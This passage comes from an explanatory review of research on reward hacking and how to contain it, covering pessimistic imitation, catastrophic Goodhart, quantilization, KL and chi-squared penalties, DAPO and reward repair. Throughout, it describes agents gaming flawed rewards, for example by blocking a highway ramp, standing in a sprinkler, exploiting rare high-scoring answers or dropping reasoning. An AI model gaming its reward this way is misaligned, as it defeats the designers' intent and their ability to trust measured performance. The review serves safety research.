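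The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight, so setting $\alpha = w/100$ makes this probability at least 99 per cent. The agent also asks the person less and less often, because the cubed probability of asking has a finite sum over all time.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the method with an invented travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. She varies four features of the restaurant from night to night, such as whether it has a Michelin star, with probabilities that suit each client. A client quits if convinced that the recommendations reflect someone else's habits. The imitator considered about half a million models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly three-eighths of which called for a recommendation, it queried the travel agent about 487 times on average, and no client quit in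 any of 20 runs.

The proven bounds are far weaker than this performance. If the true model has a prior weight of 1 per cent, $\alpha$ is a hundredth of that, and there are four actions, the bound on the sum of cubed probabilities is about $10^{16}$. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that an event which is very unlikely under the person stays unlikely under the imitator. With the same settings and a task of only 100 steps, that guarantee is informative only for events whose probability under the person is below about $e^{-4{,}600{,}000}$. They call the dependence on the prior weight a weakness and suggest a long initial period of pure observation to raise that weight.

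The guarantee also requires the true model of the person to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often infeasible. They add that nobody yet knows how to approximate the method at the scale of a language model, so they could not test it. They mention an ensemble as a possible stand-in but hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong case that its members cover every plausible model. Ensembles whose members make the same errors would not meet that condition.

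### Respecting precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies pessimism to the agent's beliefs about the world instead. The agent keeps a weighted set of world models that predict observations and rewards. It takes the most likely models until their weights add up to a fraction $\beta$ of the total, then follows the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. It lets a mentor act on its behalf if a plausible guess about the mentor's policy predicts much more reward than its own cautious plan, or if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

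In the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. The safety result is that if some event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the one to cause it. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or recognise it as bad.

The proof uses the same construction as the theorem about imitators, but with the opposite effect. For any event $E$, the collection includes a world that matches the real one until $E$ happens and gives no reward afterwards. Both worlds produce the same observations until $E$ happens, so earlier data can't distinguish them. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent has to consider the second world, where it would get no reward after causing $E$. A worst-case planner therefore has a reason to avoid $E$, whereas a KL-limited agent can exploit hypotheses that the data can't rule out.

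The required pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most $(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w)$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the real world and $c_E$ is the relative weight of the copy that stops giving reward. If $c_E\,w$ is one in a million, getting this bound down to 1 per cent requires $1-\beta = 10^{-8}$. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is intractable except with very simple models.

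An agent can also respect precedent and still depart from the mentor's behaviour. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, but heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of one half. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time, and an observer will eventually become 99 per cent certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. That would probably never happen if the mentor acted alone. This is consistent with the safety result, which covers only the steps that the agent takes itself, because the mentor may take the step that finally convinces the observer.

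### When a few answers have enormous scores

A perfect reference policy doesn't make a KL penalty safe either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the designed reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is an error. Whether the penalty works depends on how often the reference policy produces answers with extreme errors. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding a threshold $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, and a light tail otherwise.

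Kwa and colleagues prove that if the designed reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a policy can be built by raising the combined probability of all answers that score above $t$ to $10/t$ and scaling down the probabilities of the other answers proportionally. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more, whatever $t$ is. The table compares a light tail, where the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$ under the reference policy, with a heavy tail, where that probability is $t^{-3}$. The last column gives the chi-squared divergence for the heavy tail.

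| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding $t$ | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

With a light tail, raising the average learned reward by ten points takes about 10 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy at every threshold. But if the tail is heavy, the divergence needed for the same gain shrinks toward zero as the agent concentrates on rarer and more extreme answers. If those answers score highly because of error in the learned reward, the true reward hardly changes, because the policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

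The last column suggests limiting chi-squared divergence, which the pessimism literature already does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's gain in average reward is at most the square root of the product of its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy and the variance of the reward under that policy. A chi-squared limit therefore bounds the gain whenever that variance is finite, even if the reward has a heavy tail. Conservative Q-learning's penalty and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound both use this divergence. Another fix is to bound the reward, though Kwa and colleagues warn that this can misstate the goal. For example, a trading agent whose reward ignored the size of very large losses would have no reason to keep them from growing.

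The theorem shows that bad policies exist near the reference policy, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that an agent trained with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely move far from the reference policy, perhaps gaining true reward. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because the agent can then raise its reward by making its rare hacks more extreme and stay at the target by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

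They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a chat model were close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail. Scores of random token sequences also looked light-tailed for one model and were ambiguous for the other. They then searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1 per cent of the time would gain only 0.026 points of reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out more extreme ones.

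Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. However, Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall as training went on, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true reward are linked in practice. They give an example where the true reward follows a normal distribution and the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of the true reward, but is nonzero only where the true reward lies between −1 and 1. Answers with very high designed rewards then come almost entirely from that band, where large errors are possible. Their true reward averages zero, so strong optimisation gains nothing.

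### Sampling from the better actions

A KL limit constrains an average, so it lets a policy make a few actions much more likely. *Quantilization* constrains every action separately. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015). The announcement's example is an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by the designed reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities the same.

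A quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. If harm is never negative and the reference policy's expected harm is $h$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $h/q$, whatever the errors in the designed reward.

Suppose $q$ is 1 per cent and the reference policy takes some action once in a million times. The quantilizer takes that action at most once in 10,000 times, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. A policy with a KL budget of 4.6 nats and no other restriction could take the same action 38 per cent of the time. Quantilization therefore also copes better with an imperfect imitator. If the imitator gives an inhuman plan a one-in-a-million chance, a KL budget of 13.9 nats lets the agent follow that plan every time, while the quantilizer follows it at most once in 10,000 times.

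The bound depends on the reference policy's own expected harm. With $q$ at 1 per cent, a reference harm of 0.001 limits the agent's expected harm to at most 0.1, but a reference harm of 0.1 gives a bound of 10. The agent also has to choose among whole plans. If it quantilizes each of 100 steps separately, a harmful sequence of steps can become $2^{100}$ times as likely, even with $q$ at one half.

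In their second model of optimisation, Kwa and colleagues keep only the answers whose designed reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does, and then raise the threshold, which shrinks $q$. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of those answers falls back to the reference policy's average. Heavy-tailed errors thus cancel the benefit of more selective quantilization, but in this model they don't make the result worse than the reference policy's.

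### From offline to online training

Many systems learn first from a fixed data set and then continue learning by acting. Offline pessimism protects such an agent less and less as it acts, because its own experience fills the gaps in the data. This experience corrects the agent's overestimates, which is usually the purpose of acting, but it only reinforces the error when the designed reward is wrong. In the highway example, two exploratory visits to a blocked ramp lower the count-based penalty from 3 metres per second to 2.1, which is less than the 2.3 gained by blocking the ramp.

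Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, make the stronger claim that more conservative offline training makes later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimisation, setting the KL coefficient $\eta$ to 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each version online against the average score of three small reward models, and measured true performance as the share of school mathematics questions answered correctly. Their measure of cumulative hacking damage rose with conservatism, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

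The paper's explanation is that strong conservatism narrows the range of a model's answers (lowers its *entropy*), which leads it to a region where the reward models disagree and are easy to exploit. Most of the paper's own measurements don't fit this. Entropy after offline training was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three versions, and during online training the most conservative version's entropy rose slightly instead of collapsing. That version's answers were also the closest to the reward models' training data, at a distance of 0.163 against 0.175 for the least conservative version. The paper reports this, yet its conclusion still says that conservatism pushes answers away from the data. Only the disagreement among the reward models fits the explanation, rising with conservatism from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09.

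The theory has a similar problem. The paper's proposition states that entropy falls or stays level as $\eta$ rises, but the proof in its appendix derives a slope that is never negative, which means entropy rises or stays level. The derivation also leaves out the reference policy's probabilities, and when those are included, entropy can rise or fall.

Three conditions give little evidence of a trend. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation and a p-value below 0.05, but three unrelated numbers fall in increasing order one time in six. The paper also fits a power law with three adjustable constants to the three results, so the fit is exact whatever the data, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge.

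The damage score is hard to interpret. It divides the reward models' score and the true score by their values at the start of online training, subtracts the second ratio from the first, and adds up only the positive gaps. A starting value close to zero makes the result very large. In the least conservative run, the gap reached −3 million, about what one would see if a run began with no correct answers and later got 36 per cent right, because the formula replaces a starting score of zero with roughly 0.0000001. By the paper's definition, a negative gap means that true performance has grown more than the reward models' score, though Sahoo and colleagues read it the other way. The gaps were negative most of the time, and the paper doesn't give the underlying accuracies, so one can't tell whether any version ended up worse at mathematics than it began.

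The design also confounds the effects of offline conservatism and the online penalty. The same $\eta$ sets the strength of both, and the online penalty measures each version's distance from its own offline checkpoint. Testing whether offline conservatism does harm would require varying it while holding the online penalty and its reference policy fixed, repeating each run several times, and reporting plain accuracy.

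## What does confinement cost in capability?

A rule that keeps an agent near its data, or near a reference policy, excludes good behaviour that nobody has tried along with the hacks. A better algorithm can't remove that loss of capability. A penalty that is too strong adds to the loss, and designers can avoid this extra loss only if they can tell how strong the penalty needs to be for the reward they are using.

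### A guarantee that stops at the data

Jiang and Xie show that a pessimistic algorithm can compete with any policy that the data cover, even if the best policy isn't among them. In simplified notation, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, for every policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - k\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi}{n}}$$

where $J$ is the return, $C_\pi$ is the coverage ratio of $\pi$, $n$ is the number of records, and $k$ collects the other factors.

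Suppose that $k/\sqrt{n}$ is 1 in the highway example. A policy that drives like the average person earns 50 and has a ratio of 1, so the agent earns at least 49. A policy that drives like the best people earns 60 and has a ratio of 25, so the agent earns at least 55. Four times as many records would raise that floor to 57.5, but no amount of ordinary driving data could raise it above 60. A coordinated merge by automated cars might earn 80, but no record contains one, so its ratio is infinite and the formula gives no floor for it. The blocked ramp also has an infinite ratio.

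Agents sometimes do better than their guarantees. MOPO's jumping robot scored more than twice as high as its best recorded run because the learned simulator was still accurate slightly beyond the data. But that robot's reward for jumping was correct. If the reward is doubtful outside the data, the designer wants to limit the agent's ability to go beyond the data.

A pessimistic agent can also miss reward that the data would let it earn. Jiang and Xie give an example similar to the following. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives a reward somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. An agent that goes by the lower bound always takes the first action, and loses 0.2 if the other turns out to give 0.7. An agent that takes each action half the time loses at most 0.1. Taking each action half the time is the better choice if the range reflects too few records, but a designer has more reason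 to prefer the lower bound if the 0.7 may come from a flaw in the reward.

### How much of the improvement is left?

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents in simulators on a designed reward minus a penalty for distance from a reference policy. They also trained agents directly on the true reward, which a real designer couldn't do. The results allow a simple measure of the cost:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{confined agent} - \text{reference policy}}{\text{agent trained on the true reward} - \text{reference policy}}$$

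with all three scored by the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the designed reward leaves out their political cost. In the blood-sugar simulator, it gives insulin, and the designed reward puts saving money first. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the designed reward also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The scores are medians over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and blood sugar.

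| Simulator | Reference policy | Designed reward, no penalty | Designed reward, best penalty | True reward | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 21% |
| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 | 124% |

Confinement reduced performance only slightly in traffic and blood-sugar control, and prevented enormous losses. In the pandemic simulator, it gave up almost four-fifths of the available improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), which uses the same reference policy for the pandemic simulator, describes it as imitating the strategies of real governments. The agent trained on the true reward scored so much better than those strategies that its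 policy probably differed greatly from them, in which case a penalty on distance from the reference policy would rule it out.

The grid-world share exceeds 100 per cent, so the agent trained on the true reward must have fallen short of the best policy for that reward. If the same happened in the other simulators, their shares are too high.

The shares also depend on what the penalty measures. The table shows results for the best of several occupancy penalties. With penalties that compare only the actions chosen in each state, the best shares were 73 per cent in traffic, 18 per cent in the grid world and about 1 per cent in the pandemic, and the blood-sugar agent did slightly worse than its reference policy.

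Laidlaw and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model, with a large reward model in place of the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, the best confined policy 16.94 and the unpenalised policy 9.16. They didn't train a policy on the large reward model, because enough optimisation could hack that model too, so we can't tell how much of the possible improvement the confined policy's gain of 0.57 represents.

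### Choosing the penalty without the true reward

The table reports the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Someone who can compute the true reward does not need a designed reward, so a real designer must choose the strength another way.

Laidlaw and colleagues' theory does offer a formula. They prove that a policy improves on the reference policy's true reward if its gain in designed reward exceeds $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancies and

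$$\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the designed reward over the reference policy's behaviour, and $r$ is the correlation between the designed and true rewards over the same behaviour. If $r$ is 0.6, $\lambda$ is $0.8\sigma$. If $r$ is 0.9, $\lambda$ is $0.44\sigma$. A designer can compute $\sigma$ from a log, but computing $r$ also requires the true reward.

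A designer who knows only that $r$ is positive could safely take the largest value the formula allows, $\lambda = \sigma$, but the agent could then do no better than copy the reference policy. Under the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound, no policy can raise the average designed reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the penalty would always be at least as large as the gain. To get any improvement from this method, the designer has to rely on some estimate of how good the reward is.

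People could estimate $r$ by judging a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, because $r$ concerns only behaviour that this policy already shows. With 400 judgements and a true correlation of 0.6, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.03. Random noise in the judgements would lower the measured correlation and so strengthen the penalty, which is the safer error. A bias that the judges share with the designed reward would raise the measured correlation and so weaken the penalty.

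Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths, mostly between $\sigma/100$ and $\sigma$ for the chi-squared penalty. Penalties on occupancy seemed to work over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions, so a poorly chosen strength does less harm. But a setting that works in one study may not work in another. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the search in the traffic simulator with shorter training, a KL penalty did best, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues had found chi-squared best. The best KL strength was the largest of the seven they tried, so an even stronger penalty might have been better. They acknowledge that they chose it with "privileged access" to the true reward.

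The experiments with offline agents trained on negated rewards also used true scores to tune the degree of pessimism. Such results show what confinement can achieve with a well-chosen penalty, but they probably overstate what a designer would get by guessing the penalty.

### Too much caution about familiar actions

Conservative Q-learning's penalty on an action depends on that action's share of the logged data. The method's scores fell when Zhang and colleagues mixed more random data into expert logs in 2021, even though the log with the most random data still held 100,000 expert transitions.

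Suppose a state offers ten actions. The expert always takes the same one, and the random policy takes each equally often. If half the records come from each policy, the expert's action makes up 55 per cent of them, and the penalty for always taking it is $0.82\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. If nine-tenths of the records come from the random policy, the expert's action makes up 19 per cent and the penalty rises to $4.3\alpha$, even though the action is as good as before and the log still contains plenty of evidence for it.

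Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that training draws records at random and so rarely uses the expert ones. They group similar records into clusters and draw from the small ones more often than random sampling would. With an intermediate setting, a cluster that makes up 10 per cent of the log supplies 25 per cent of the training records.

They also relax the penalty state by state. In state $s$, their version replaces conservative Q-learning's usual charge of $\alpha\chi^2(s)$ with

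$$\alpha\,\max\{\chi^2(s) - \Delta,\; 0\}$$

so a policy can differ from the data by an amount $\Delta$ for free. In the earlier choice between a common and a rare action, $\Delta = 5$ would raise the rare action's share of the best mixture from 32.5 to 77 per cent.

This freedom weakens the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimated values stay below the true ones if $\alpha$ is large enough, but the required $\alpha$ is inversely proportional to the penalty before it is multiplied by $\alpha$. That penalty is zero in any state where the policy stays within the unpenalized range, so no finite $\alpha$ is enough there unless the data contain no sampling error. The method did better than earlier ones on most of their benchmarks, so the missing guarantee didn't matter much on those tasks.

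BSPO, the 2025 support rule for language models, goes further in the same direction. It does not penalize a token for being uncommon once the token passes the threshold.

These repairs make sense if the only problem is too few records. If the log contains some hacks, the repairs also remove protection against them. Suppose a car blocks the ramp in 1 per cent of the records for a certain traffic state. Conservative Q-learning penalises a policy that always blocks the ramp in that state by $99\alpha$, but a support rule with a threshold below 1 per cent allows it without penalty. Sampling small clusters more often would make the hack more prominent in training, particularly since Zhang and colleagues include the reward among the features that define a cluster.

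### More data, less protection

Designers can raise the limit on an agent's performance by collecting more varied data, but *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that this makes the agent more sensitive to errors in the reward. In the paper's tests, data from many policies improved the hopping robot's performance when the reward was correct and worsened it when the reward was negated.

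When the reward is doubtful, the behaviour recorded in new data matters more than how exploratory the data are, although the usual advice in reinforcement learning is to explore as much as possible. Records of a coordinated merge, made by a test team that watched the traffic, would let the agent reach better performance without exposing it to a new flaw in the reward. Records from a policy that explored at random would also allow better performance, but they would probably include some stationary cars on the ramp, which could expose the agent to such a flaw.

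### Reasoning models without the KL penalty

Some developers have decided that the penalty on distance isn't worth the lost capability. The standard penalty is part of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method for training language models to solve problems. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, then makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. As *BFS-PO* (2026) describes, GRPO also subtracts from its training objective $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from a frozen reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

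*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models, removes the penalty for moving away from the starting model. It argues that the restriction isn't necessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point. This explains why the penalty would hinder training, but it doesn't show that moving far is safe. The recipe also avoids reward models, because they are susceptible to reward hacking, and instead gives a reward of 1 for an answer equivalent to the known correct one and −1 otherwise. When a question has a checkable answer, this reward is right however unusual the reasoning, so moving far is much less risky.

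The practice has continued. *FIPO* (2026), a later method for reasoning, takes DAPO as its main point of comparison. Other experiments have found reasons to keep some penalty:

- *APO* (2025) tested models that handle images as well as text. Without the penalty, the model did better on visual mathematics problems for most of training, but its performance later declined, while the model with the penalty kept improving. The penalised model also did better throughout on general benchmarks. The paper attributes the decline to forgetting.
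- *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that GRPO with a small $\beta$ drifted towards short answers, some with no reasoning at all, that still earned a positive reward. DAPO without the penalty did poorly when each group had only two answers.
- *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the reward came only at the end of a task, with errors rising as training went on.

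The short answers may not strictly count as reward hacking, since a correct answer without reasoning is still correct. The designer presumably wanted the reasoning, but the rule didn't reward it. The paper traces the drift to GRPO's averaging over the length of each answer, which gives a token in a 100-token answer ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token one. DAPO weights all tokens equally, and the paper reports that this reduces the problem.

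The KL term in *Target Policy Optimization* also serves a different purpose from the one DAPO removed. It penalises distance from the policy that produced the latest batch of answers. That policy changes during training, so the term keeps each update small without limiting how far the model can move in total. If every update raised a token's probability by 20 per cent, thirteen updates would make it more than ten times as likely. Training can therefore need a KL penalty for stability even when the reward is perfectly correct, and such a penalty doesn't necessarily confine the model to a trusted region.

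A rule that checks answers is reliable only for the task it checks. The general benchmarks in *APO* measure skills that the reasoning reward did not cover. The penalty preserved these skills by keeping the model near its starting point, but it also lowered the model's peak performance on the reasoning task.

### Repairing the reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that if the reference policy is poor, a penalty for departing from it can't succeed at any strength. A strong penalty keeps the agent close to poor behaviour, and a weak one lets it exploit the reward. They propose correcting the reward without tying the agent to the reference policy.

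Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), adds a learned correction $g$ to the designed reward. In each round, it trains a policy on the corrected reward, runs this policy and the reference policy, and asks which of two runs is better. It then chooses $g$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{conflict}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]$$

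where $\tau$ stands for a run and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over that run. The first term measures how badly the corrected reward predicts the recorded preferences. The second discourages any correction to pairs that the designed reward already ranked correctly. The third applies to pairs that it ranked wrongly, and discourages corrections to the better run.

On the highway, the designed reward ranks a blocked ramp above ordinary merging, and a person would reverse the order. Training could correct the order by raising the reward for ordinary merging or by lowering the reward for the blocked ramp, and the third term favours the latter. If the reward for ordinary merging rose instead, the agent would learn to drive like the reference policy and would again be confined to its behaviour. This happened in the tomato grid when the researchers left out the two extra terms. The robot overvalued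 the tomatoes that the reference policy watered and didn't explore the rest.

Comparing the agent's top-ranked behaviour with a reference also takes less feedback than comparing random pairs. Suppose there are 100 options, and the designed reward wrongly ranks a bad one first and the best one second. One comparison between the bad option and a mediocre reference is enough to demote the bad one, and the agent then picks the best. With random pairs, it would take 50 comparisons on average to include the bad option.

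The researchers tested the method in the same four simulators, with weak reference policies in several of them. Each round used 361 comparisons in traffic and the tomato grid, 1,521 in blood-sugar control and 6,241 in the pandemic. After two rounds, repair did much better than every rival method except in traffic, where it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. The rivals included the distance penalty, with its type and strength chosen using the true reward. Repair also outperformed the reference policy in every simulator. It worked about as well with a reference policy that acted at random, because that policy serves only as a contrast and doesn't limit the agent.

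The experiments simulated all the preferences from the true reward, so nobody has yet shown that people would supply them reliably. At a minute per preference, a person would need about 208 hours to complete two rounds in the pandemic simulator. In the tomato grid, performance fell when the simulated judgements became noisier, so that the chance of judging a pair correctly dropped, for example, from 90 to 75 per cent. The method also failed there when it started from a random reward, because it needs a designed reward that is partly right.

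A repaired reward still isn't safe to optimise without limit. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, longer training on the repaired reward gave the same or better results. In blood-sugar control, performance eventually declined, probably because the agent had found flaws in the reward that no comparison had covered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new policies for no longer than the policies that produced the comparisons.

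Repair can also stop too early. If the agent already behaves better than the reference policy and the designed reward ranks the two correctly, the method changes nothing, even if the reward for a much better option is too low. In the researchers' example, the agent never tries the best option. Their theorem guarantees only that the final policy does at least as well as the reference policy, and it assumes error-free preferences.

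The method has to run the hacking policy before anyone can object to it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with real patients. The help-seeking imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda would suit a hospital better because it asks a person before it acts, but nobody knows how to run it at the scale of a language model.

Laidlaw and colleagues' formula doesn't directly justify combining the two approaches by weakening the penalty once the reward is better. Its $r$ is the correlation over the reference policy's behaviour, and repair mostly changes the reward for behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows. If human drivers never block ramps, correcting the reward for blocked ramps leaves $r$, and therefore $\lambda$, almost unchanged. The formula would justify a weaker penalty only if the designer also adopted a new reference policy that had learned from the repaired reward. Hatgis-Kessell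 and colleagues tried using each round's policy as the reference for the next with two of the rival methods, and found no substantial improvement.
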